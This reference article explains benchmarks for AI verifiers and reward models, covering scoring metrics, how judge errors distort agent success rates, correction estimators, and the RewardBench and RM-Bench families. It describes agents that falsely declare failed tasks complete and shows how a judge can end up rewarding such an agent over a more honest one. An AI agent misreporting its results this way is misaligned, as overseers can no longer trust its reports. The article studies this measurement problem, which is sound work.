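# Benchmarks that test verifiers and reward models rather than the agents they grade

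## What a verifier is and how its verdicts are scored

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment such as a browser, phone or desktop computer. People can check whether the agent did the task, but slowly and at some expense, so researchers mostly leave the decision to a program, and increasingly to another AI model. Researchers call this program or model a grader, a judge, an autorater, a reward model or a verifier. "Verifier" is the broadest term, covering anything that takes a task and a response and returns a verdict. Verifiers make mistakes, and their verdicts are used in leaderboards and to train later models, so several groups have built benchmarks that test the verifier instead of the agent.

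A verifier of agents usually reads a trajectory, the record of one run. The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders of agents that operate desktop software, represents a trajectory as the sequence q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where q is the user's instruction, each o is a screenshot, each r is the agent's stated reason for its next step, and each a is the step itself. This record is distinct from the result of the run. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

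In one case from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal of a certain kind. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the verifier, a model that graded the run, wrongly recorded a purchase.

The model that graded this run is a judge, meaning a verifier made by prompting a language model or a vision-language model (one that also reads images). The expert's verdict is the gold label, the answer that counts as correct when researchers test a verifier. If a developer had used the judge's verdicts to train the shopping agent, the judge would have been a reward model and the agent would have been the policy, the model whose outputs the reward model scores. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, uses the term false success for a case that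 misleads such judges, in which the agent declares a task complete but has failed it.

### Forms of verifier and uses of a verdict

The oldest kind of verifier is a set of rules or tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, runs a project's test suite on the agent's fix. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses scripts that inspect files, settings and databases after the agent stops. Such checks are fast, inexpensive to run and give the same answer every time, but Anthropic notes that they can reject valid solutions that the test's writer did not expect. In Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, some tests depended on a file path that was not in the instructions, so an agent could do the work and still fail. Sun and colleagues point out that hand-written checks are also useless on an archive of old trajectories, because the live environment they need to inspect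 is gone.

Prompted judges can read such an archive, but how much of it they read varies a good deal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known judges. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots but not the final answer. In the cereal case, WebVoyager's judge would have to infer the missing checkout from the images, while WebJudge could look for it in the actions.

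In the narrow sense, a reward model is a model trained to grade. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained two on about 100,000 judgments from other models. In practice, the term describes what a model does more than how it was built, and most of the "reward models" in *CUARewardBench* are general vision-language models with a grading prompt. A native verifier is the grader that ships with an agent benchmark, whether it is a set of rules or a model acting as a judge.

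People put the verdicts to four main uses:

- **Scoring a benchmark.** The share of accepted runs becomes the agent's published success rate.
- **Filtering training data.** Developers collect many trajectories, keep those that the verifier accepts, and train a model to imitate them.
- **Rewarding reinforcement learning.** The policy attempts tasks, and the verdict on each attempt determines which behavior the training strengthens.
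- **Choosing among samples.** In best-of-N selection, a system produces N outputs for the same task and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest.

The harm a verifier's mistake does depends on how the verifier is used. When it filters training data, rejecting good runs wastes money, but accepting bad ones trains the next model to fail convincingly. In reinforcement learning, wrong rejections also do harm because they discourage behavior that worked. Best-of-N depends on how the verifier ranks attempts at the same task, which an average over many tasks may not reveal.

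For this reason, a developer can learn little from a single agreement figure. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates practice trajectories for agents and filters them with a language-model verifier. In an audit, human annotators agreed with the verifier on 87 of 100 trajectories (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The 13 disagreements would do more harm as wrong acceptances, which put bad trajectories into the training data, than as wrong rejections, which only shrink it.

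### What each kind of benchmark holds fixed

In an agent benchmark, the tasks and the grader stay the same while the agent changes. If agent A scores 60% and agent B scores 50%, people usually conclude that A is better at the tasks, which assumes the grader's verdicts are correct.

A verifier benchmark keeps a fixed set of recorded agent outputs, each with a gold label, and changes only the grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing judges, uses separate terms for datasets that test models and datasets that test judges. It uses "benchmark" for a set of prompts that elicits responses from the models being compared, and "golden set" for the prompts, responses and gold labels used to evaluate the judges.

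OSReward has 1,019 trajectories with human verdicts, and Sun and colleagues gave all of them to 27 judges under one protocol. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, had no tools, and had to answer success or failure. Since every judge read the same runs in the same format, differences in their scores come from the judges. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* similarly uses human verdicts on 278 tasks, but it ranks whole grading frameworks rather than bare models. A verifier is a model together with its prompt and its way of selecting evidence, so a score under OSReward's protocol applies to that combination, and the same model might do better or worse inside a more elaborate system.

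### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a golden set contains 100 runs, of which 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A judge accepts 38 of the successes and 18 of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly succeeded** | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| **Truly failed** | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| **Total** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Every common metric comes from these four inner numbers.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
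|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that match the gold label | (38 + 42) / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 38 / 56 | 68% |
| Negative predictive value | share of rejected runs that truly failed | 42 / 44 | 95% |
| Recall (success recall, sensitivity) | share of true successes that the judge accepts | 38 / 40 | 95% |
| False negative rate | share of true successes that the judge rejects | 2 / 40 | 5% |
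| False positive rate | share of true failures that the judge accepts | 18 / 60 | 30% |
| Fail recall (specificity) | share of true failures that the judge rejects | 42 / 60 | 70% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 76 / (76 + 18 + 2) | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and fail recall | (95% + 70%) / 2 | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement corrected for chance | see below | 0.61 |

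The verifier's errors are mostly false acceptances, which its 80% accuracy does not show. It accepts almost all the successful runs but also nearly a third of the failed ones, and about one in three of the runs it accepts is a failure. It would also report a success rate of 56% for agents that succeed 40% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The judge and the gold labels agree on 80 runs of 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. The judge accepts 56% of runs, and 40% are successes according to the gold labels. If the judge's verdicts were independent of the labels, they would agree on success in 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.224 of the runs and on failure in 0.44 × 0.60 = 0.264, so chance agreement is 0.488. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.80 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.312 / 0.512 = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means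 perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. A judge that rejected every run would have 60% accuracy here but a kappa of 0.

Some of these metrics depend on the mix of successful and failed runs as well as on the judge. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades 200 runs by a weaker agent that succeeds only 20 times. It accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 54 of the 180 failures. Precision drops from 68% to 26%, and kappa from 0.61 to 0.30, while recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy do not change. So precision on a golden set does not carry over to a setting with a different success rate. *CUARewardBench* emphasizes precision and negative predictive value, which are useful for filtering data, but its set has 139 successes and 133 failures. A reward model would have much lower precision on an agent that fails nine times in ten.

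Collot and colleagues argue on these grounds that balanced accuracy should be the main metric for choosing a judge. In one of their examples, a golden set contains 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69 false alarms. B has higher accuracy (90% to 85%) because most of the responses are harmless, but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Their argument assumes that the judge will be used to compare how often different models show some behavior. Someone who has to deal with every false alarm could reasonably still prefer B.

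They also object to kappa, arguing that correcting for chance agreement adds nothing when the truth is known and the judge can simply be checked against it. Rosset and colleagues use kappa anyway and treat their verifier as one more annotator, which lets them compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. That comparison seems reasonable when the gold labels come from humans who sometimes disagree. But kappa is a poor choice for ranking judges across datasets with different success rates, as the drop to 0.30 shows.

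Balanced accuracy depends on the kind of failures in a set, though not on how many there are. A judge that rejects 70% of ordinary failures may reject a much smaller share of false successes.

Precision figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat the same class as positive. In the tables above, the positive class is success. On the SeekJudge leaderboard, it is success for whole runs but error for individual steps. If failure were the positive class in the 100-run example, the judge's precision would be 95% and its recall 70%, almost the reverse of the figures in the table.

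### Outcome and process

A run often has two correct verdicts, one on the agent's conduct and one on the outcome, although the scoring described so far assumes only one. For example, an agent may find the right product at the right shop but be unable to add it to the cart because the site requires a login that the user never supplied. If the agent reports the problem and stops, it has acted correctly throughout, but the user's task remains undone.

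Rosset and colleagues give each run two labels. The outcome label is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and here it is no. The process label is a measure of how well the agent acted given what the environment allowed, and here it is full credit. If the agent had got round the wall by using another source and delivered a correct result, both labels would be positive. If it had picked the wrong product, which was within its control, both would be negative.

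Rosset and colleagues compute a process score from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi. It earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a total of 10/13, or 0.77. That is just short of the 0.8 required for a process success. If no direct flight had existed, the third criterion would not have applied, and the same work would have scored 9/9.

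*CUARewardBench* uses "process" in a narrower sense. There, an outcome reward model gives one verdict on the whole trajectory, and a process reward model gives a separate verdict on each step.

Even an outcome label depends on a convention. Sun and colleagues instructed annotators to fail any answer the agent had not obtained or checked through the environment, even if it was correct. Rosset and colleagues count an agent as successful if it stops just before a binding transaction that the user has not authorized. For a task that says to buy a face wash on Amazon, their rubric asks for progress only up to that point. Under this rule, an unfinished purchase can count as a success, but a judge that reports the purchase as completed is still wrong about what happened.

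The choice of label also changes a verifier's score. If a judge accepts the login-wall run, its verdict is a false positive under the outcome label but correct under the process label.

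## How a verifier's errors distort the measurement of an agent

The judge in the 100-run example would report a success rate of 56% for agents that succeed 40% of the time. Three numbers determine that figure: the agent's true success rate p, the verifier's true positive rate (TPR, another name for recall) and its false positive rate (FPR). A run counts as a success in the report if the agent succeeded and the verifier accepted it, or if the agent failed and the verifier accepted it anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives

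reported success = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

With p = 0.40, TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.30, this is 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56.

Wrong rejections lower the reported success rate and wrong acceptances raise it, so they cancel at one value of the true rate p. That value is FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. For this judge it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, so the judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 86% and understates it for any agent above 86%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, whose errors cancel at 75%.

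With the 100-run judge, an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks would score 36.5%, and an agent that never succeeds would score 30%. Scores are therefore least trustworthy on new, difficult benchmarks, where most runs fail and the judge may wrongly accept any of those failures.

### Comparing two agents

Inflated scores might not matter to someone who only wants to know which agent is better. If the verifier has the same error rates for both agents, subtracting one reported rate from the other leaves

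reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two classes. Here J is 0.65, so agents with true rates of 50% and 40% score 62.5% and 56%. The agents stay in the correct order as long as J is positive, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, and an evaluator needs roughly 1/J² times as many tasks (about 2.4 times) to distinguish it from noise. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2.

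Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes, 10% of failures in which the agent reports that it got stuck, and 45% of failures in which the agent reports success. If agent A reports its failures and agent B always reports success, the judge can score B higher even when A completes more tasks.

| | True success | TPR | FPR | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Reported success |
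|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **Agent B** | 40% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 36% | 27% | 63% |

Agent B is actually 10 points worse than Agent A, but the verifier scores it 13 points higher. A false positive rate of just over 23% on B's failures would have been enough to put it ahead. Running both agents on ten times as many tasks would narrow the error bars but leave the ranking wrong.

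The judge in this example can have different error rates for different agents without knowing which agent it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) bases its analysis on this point. Agents produce different mixes of trajectories, so the rates can differ even if the judge treats each kind of trajectory the same way whichever agent produced it. The paper cites, but does not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which one judge's recall fell from 84% on the shortest third of runs to 18% on the longest. Length may not be the cause, but such a judge would often deny credit to an agent whose successful runs are long.

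Which model acts as judge can matter too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Kim and colleagues then graded the models using one model's answers as the key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer wrong if it got the question wrong itself. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Equal error rates would produce some of this pattern, because of the crossing point described above, but they would not explain why judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own provider or family.

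### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the first formula for p:

p = (reported − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the 100-run judge, this gives (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40, the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator and comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For a graded agent, success corresponds to the disease and the verdict to the test.

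The correction requires TPR to exceed FPR. If a verifier accepts successes and failures equally often, the denominator is zero, and the reported rate is the same whatever the agent does. The correction also fails when the verifier reports no positives. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor deployed transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects although human reviewers confirmed 23. Defects are the positive class there, so the reported rate is zero and the corrected estimate is zero or negative.

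In practice, TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a golden set. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, based on the variance

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where r is the reported rate, n is the number of runs that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled failures and successes. Suppose the judge grades an unlimited number of runs, so the first term vanishes, and the golden set has the 60 failures and 40 successes of the earlier example. The corrected estimate is then 40% plus or minus about 11 points. The failures account for almost nine-tenths of the remaining variance, so extra labels would do the most good there. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample of each class and using it to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

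Using those 100 labels on the agent's own runs instead, without the judge, would give 40% plus or minus about 10 points, which is slightly more precise. When a judge's two error rates are equal, correcting its scores can beat directly labeling the same number of runs only if both rates are below about 15%, and near that limit only for agents that succeed about half the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labeling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of model responses.

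The better argument for the correction is that an evaluator can reuse one golden set for many agents. The correction works even if the golden set and the runs being graded have different success rates, because it uses only the error rates within each class. Some competing methods, including the basic form of prediction-powered inference, become biased then. But TPR and FPR must be the same in the golden set and the graded runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a typical use, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs, applied the correction to 65,704, and listed the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

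Agents A and B violate that assumption. If an evaluator measures the judge on A's runs and applies the result to both agents, A's score stays at 50%, but B's rises from 63% to (0.63 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 66%, even further from the true 40%. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains after a shared correction:

[p × (agent's TPR − shared TPR) + (1 − p) × (agent's FPR − shared FPR)] / (shared TPR − shared FPR).

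For B this is 0.60 × 0.35 / 0.80, or 26 points. Applying the same correction to every agent cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the corrected score is an increasing linear function of the original score. The correction divides the gap between two agents by J, which makes a false lead larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real model answers. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval, 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

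Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. A more robust method, PPI++, starts from human labels on a model's own answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large and its interval excluded the true gap. On mathematics questions, where the models were within 0.3 points of each other, the shared correction again produced a confident lead for Qwen, although the judge's J did not differ detectably between them. When two models are close, the comparison can therefore be wrong even if a check finds no difference in the judge's error rates.

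Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit instead. People label a random sample of each agent's runs, drawn with known probabilities, and the evaluator uses those labels to correct the estimates based on the judge. In a simulation with four agents, a shared correction never recovered the full ranking in 250 repetitions and was off by as much as 24.5 points, even though it used the judge's exact average error rates. The audited estimates had a bias below 0.3 points.

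An evaluator could also measure the judge separately on each kind of trajectory and reuse those figures, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. In another of their simulations, with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, the average error was still 7.7 points with 4,800 labels, compared with about 2 points for an audit of 12% of the new runs. Both simulations are partly synthetic, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a real evaluation.

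### Why resampling has a ceiling

The success rate also determines precision, and so how much a single acceptance is worth:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by TPR / FPR, which is about 3.2 for the 100-run judge. At p = 0.40 the odds go from 2:3 to about 2:1, and at p = 0.10 they go from 1:9 to roughly 1:3, which gives the precision figures of 68% and 26% reported earlier. At p = 0.01, an accepted run has a 3% chance of being correct.

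This limits how much a weak agent can gain from resampling, a popular method that runs the agent on the same task until the verifier accepts an attempt. If each attempt at a difficult task has a 10% chance of success, the first accepted attempt has a 26% chance of being correct, whether it was the first try or the fiftieth. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that this caps the accuracy resampling can reach, however much computing is used.

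*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The chance that it submits a correct answer is precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, which is 0.365 here.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted one is correct |
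|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 26% |

After ten attempts, the agent has probably solved the task, but the verifier cannot identify which attempt solved it. If the verifier's false positive rate were zero, the ceiling on the agent's success rate would be 100%, even if the verifier rejected most correct attempts, because the agent could keep trying until the verifier accepted a correct attempt.

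Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its original unit tests as the verifier and the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ as the ground truth. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models, as the formula predicts. For some weak models, even accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

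The danger also grew with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems early, so late acceptances came mostly from difficult problems, where p is small. When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was four times the reward for accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is one minus precision. By that definition, weaker models have higher rates. Iyengar used the definition in this reference, the share of wrong answers that the tests accept, and found the opposite trend on the same benchmark. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. Suppose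 a weak model solves 10% of problems, a strong one solves 85%, and the tests accept every correct solution. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong answers and 31% of the strong one's, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong one's.

Taking a majority vote among more judges raises the ceiling only if it raises the ratio TPR / FPR. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, drawing each verdict at random from eight language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, so the ratio rose. On the mathematics questions of MATH-500, the vote increased acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, which slightly lowered the ratio. A third of the wrong answers there were each accepted by at least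 six of the eight judges, and voting does not correct a mistake that most judges share.

If a verifier gives scores, a developer can avoid a fixed accuracy ceiling by raising the acceptance threshold. The limit then depends on the ROC curve, which shows how the verifier's true and false positive rates change together as the threshold rises. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N selection on a given task. With unlimited compute, the two methods reach the same accuracy, which cannot be predicted from results with small numbers of samples. This limit depends on whether the highest-scoring attempts are correct, and a verifier with good average accuracy may still misjudge those attempts.

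### What a verifier's test set needs

If an agent succeeds on 10% of tasks, the odds that a run is correct are 1:9. For 90% of accepted runs to be correct, those odds must rise to 9:1, so the verifier must accept correct runs at at least 81 times the rate it accepts failed ones. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95, its false positive rate (FPR) must therefore be below 1.2%. A test set with 60 failures is too small to establish this. Even if the verifier rejected all 60, its true FPR could plausibly be as high as 5%. Ruling out an FPR above 1.2% would take about 250 failures with no wrong acceptances.

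The failures in a verifier's test set should be ones that agents really produce. The judge of agents A and B has a false positive rate of 10% on one agent's failures and 45% on the other's. Testing it on obviously broken runs would make that rate look lower than it is for either agent.

For the same reason, the runs should come from several agents, with results reported separately for each. If A and B each contributed 100 runs, the judge would accept 32 of their 110 failures, and the pooled FPR of 29% would match neither agent's own rate. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between any two models being compared.

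Such figures cover only the agents in the set, and a new agent may fail in new ways. For verifiers that output a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar ran 19 reward models on wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model, and at a fixed threshold 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. After he reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger agent has to measure again how many wrong answers pass and, if there are too many, write better tests.

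## Tests on answers whose quality is already known

The oldest verifier benchmarks test reward models on short text answers from chatbots. Each item has a prompt, one better answer and one or more worse ones. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of items in which the better answer gets the highest score.

The test resembles the way developers train most reward models. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people chose, and fit the scores to predict those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

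P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. The training penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(worse − better)), where "worse" and "better" are the scores of the worse and better answers. The penalty is about 0.1 if the better answer leads by 2.2 and 2.3 if it trails by 2.2.

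In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. By the formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one and a 54.5% chance of losing to the long one. An accuracy test counts these as one win and one loss, although the scores in the win differ by only 0.01.

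The formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to every score for one prompt changes neither the predictions nor the training penalty. Scores for different prompts may therefore not be comparable. Suppose a reward model gives 6 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one on an easy prompt, and 3 and 1 on a hard prompt. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept both right answers also accepts the wrong answer to the easy prompt. Best-of-N selection would work with these scores, but a filter that accepts or rejects single answers would not. Developers therefore cannot get a filter's true and false positive rates from ranking accuracy.

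### From RewardBench to Preference Proxy Evaluations

Developers used to test reward models on pairs of answers held back from their preference data. People disagree about many such pairs, which limits accuracy on the common test sets to between 60% and 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Lambert and colleagues instead assembled 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or an incorrect fact in the other answer. The pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning (mostly code and mathematics).

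Many of the chat pairs compare an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. In the easiest subset, the better answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page on Hugging Face, the better texts in this subset average 2,283 characters and the worse ones 646, including the prompt. A reward model could do well on it by choosing the longer text. Doing so would lower its score on other subsets, including a set of adversarial pairs in which the wrong answer is about twice as long as the right one.

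The top model in the original RewardBench paper scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on chat and 76.8 on difficult chat. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation and notes that it favors reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. RewardBench's maintainers have frozen the leaderboard and warn that many of the top models were unintentionally trained on contaminated data.

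In nearly every domain of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers, so that the two would not come from models of different strength. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked that the originals were right and the altered versions wrong. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong. The exception is harmful requests, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the unsafe answers.

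GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Comparing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Leading reward models in 2024 scored 46.6% on these, worse than chance. The best model listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons and 96.0% overall.

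Style still misleads some current judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities and costs 277 times less than GPT-6 Astra. JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) addresses a different weakness, which is that many wrong answers are created artificially. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that researchers who alter a good answer or rewrite a prompt to force an error also influence what the errors look like. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that made reward models common.) Half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast in Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers from 20 models.

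The other half uses 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks with automatic checks. Each prompt has 32 answers sampled from a single model, so the mistakes are ones the model made itself. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. On pairs of right and wrong answers from this half, the best reward model scored 69% and a baseline that rewards only verbosity scored 46%.

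### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench, from the same group at the Allen Institute for AI. The group wanted prompts that were not already in the evaluations developers use on finished chatbots. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot and agreed to share. The group checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap.

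In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random choice scores 25% instead of 50%. Each domain has its own way of establishing which answer is right.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factuality** | 475 | factual errors | agreement of two language models, with spot checks |
| **Precise instruction following** | 160 | they break a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | verifier functions, plus a manual check |
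| **Math** | 183 | wrong result | majority vote among sampled answers, plus a manual check |
| **Safety** | 450 | they comply with a request that a model should refuse | GPT-4o with written rubrics, plus a manual check |
| **Focus** | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | the way the answers were produced |
| **Ties** | 102 | they are incorrect, while several other answers are correct | manual writing and checking, with AI help |

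For Factuality, some models answered normally and others included subtle errors as instructed. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

For instruction following, small programs called verifier functions test whether an answer obeys the constraint. An answer can obey it and still be poor, so all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues also removed constraints that tended to ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

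In Math, several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the reference. A small Llama model compared the answers with that reference, but its judgments were not fully reliable, so people verified every item. They also verified every Safety item, and Malik and colleagues left out categories where reasonable people disagree about what a model should do. The right answer to each Safety item is a full or partial refusal, and the three wrong answers comply, so a reward model that always favored refusals would score well. RewardBench and RM-Bench each have a separate set of harmless questions that sound alarming, on which such a reward model would score poorly.

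For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the user's question, and answers to the rewritten version serve as the wrong answers. One user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers discuss the bombing's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. Malik and colleagues checked that the method worked but did not check every item, so these labels are less certain than those in Math or Safety.

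Ties covers questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also earns credit if the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest incorrect one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. With scores of 5.0 for red, 4.6 for green and 2.0 for brown, the gap is 2.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model meets both conditions. If the scores are instead 5.0, 3.4 and 3.0, the order is still correct, but the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the spread of 1.6. In reinforcement learning, scores like these would give a policy more incentive to switch from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green."

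The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. If a reward model beats each wrong answer with probability 0.89, and its mistakes are independent, it will beat all three with probability of about 0.70. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9 on RewardBench and 72.6 on RewardBench 2. Real mistakes on the same prompt are not independent, so harder content probably contributes too, but the drop alone does not show how much.

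### Scores in 2026

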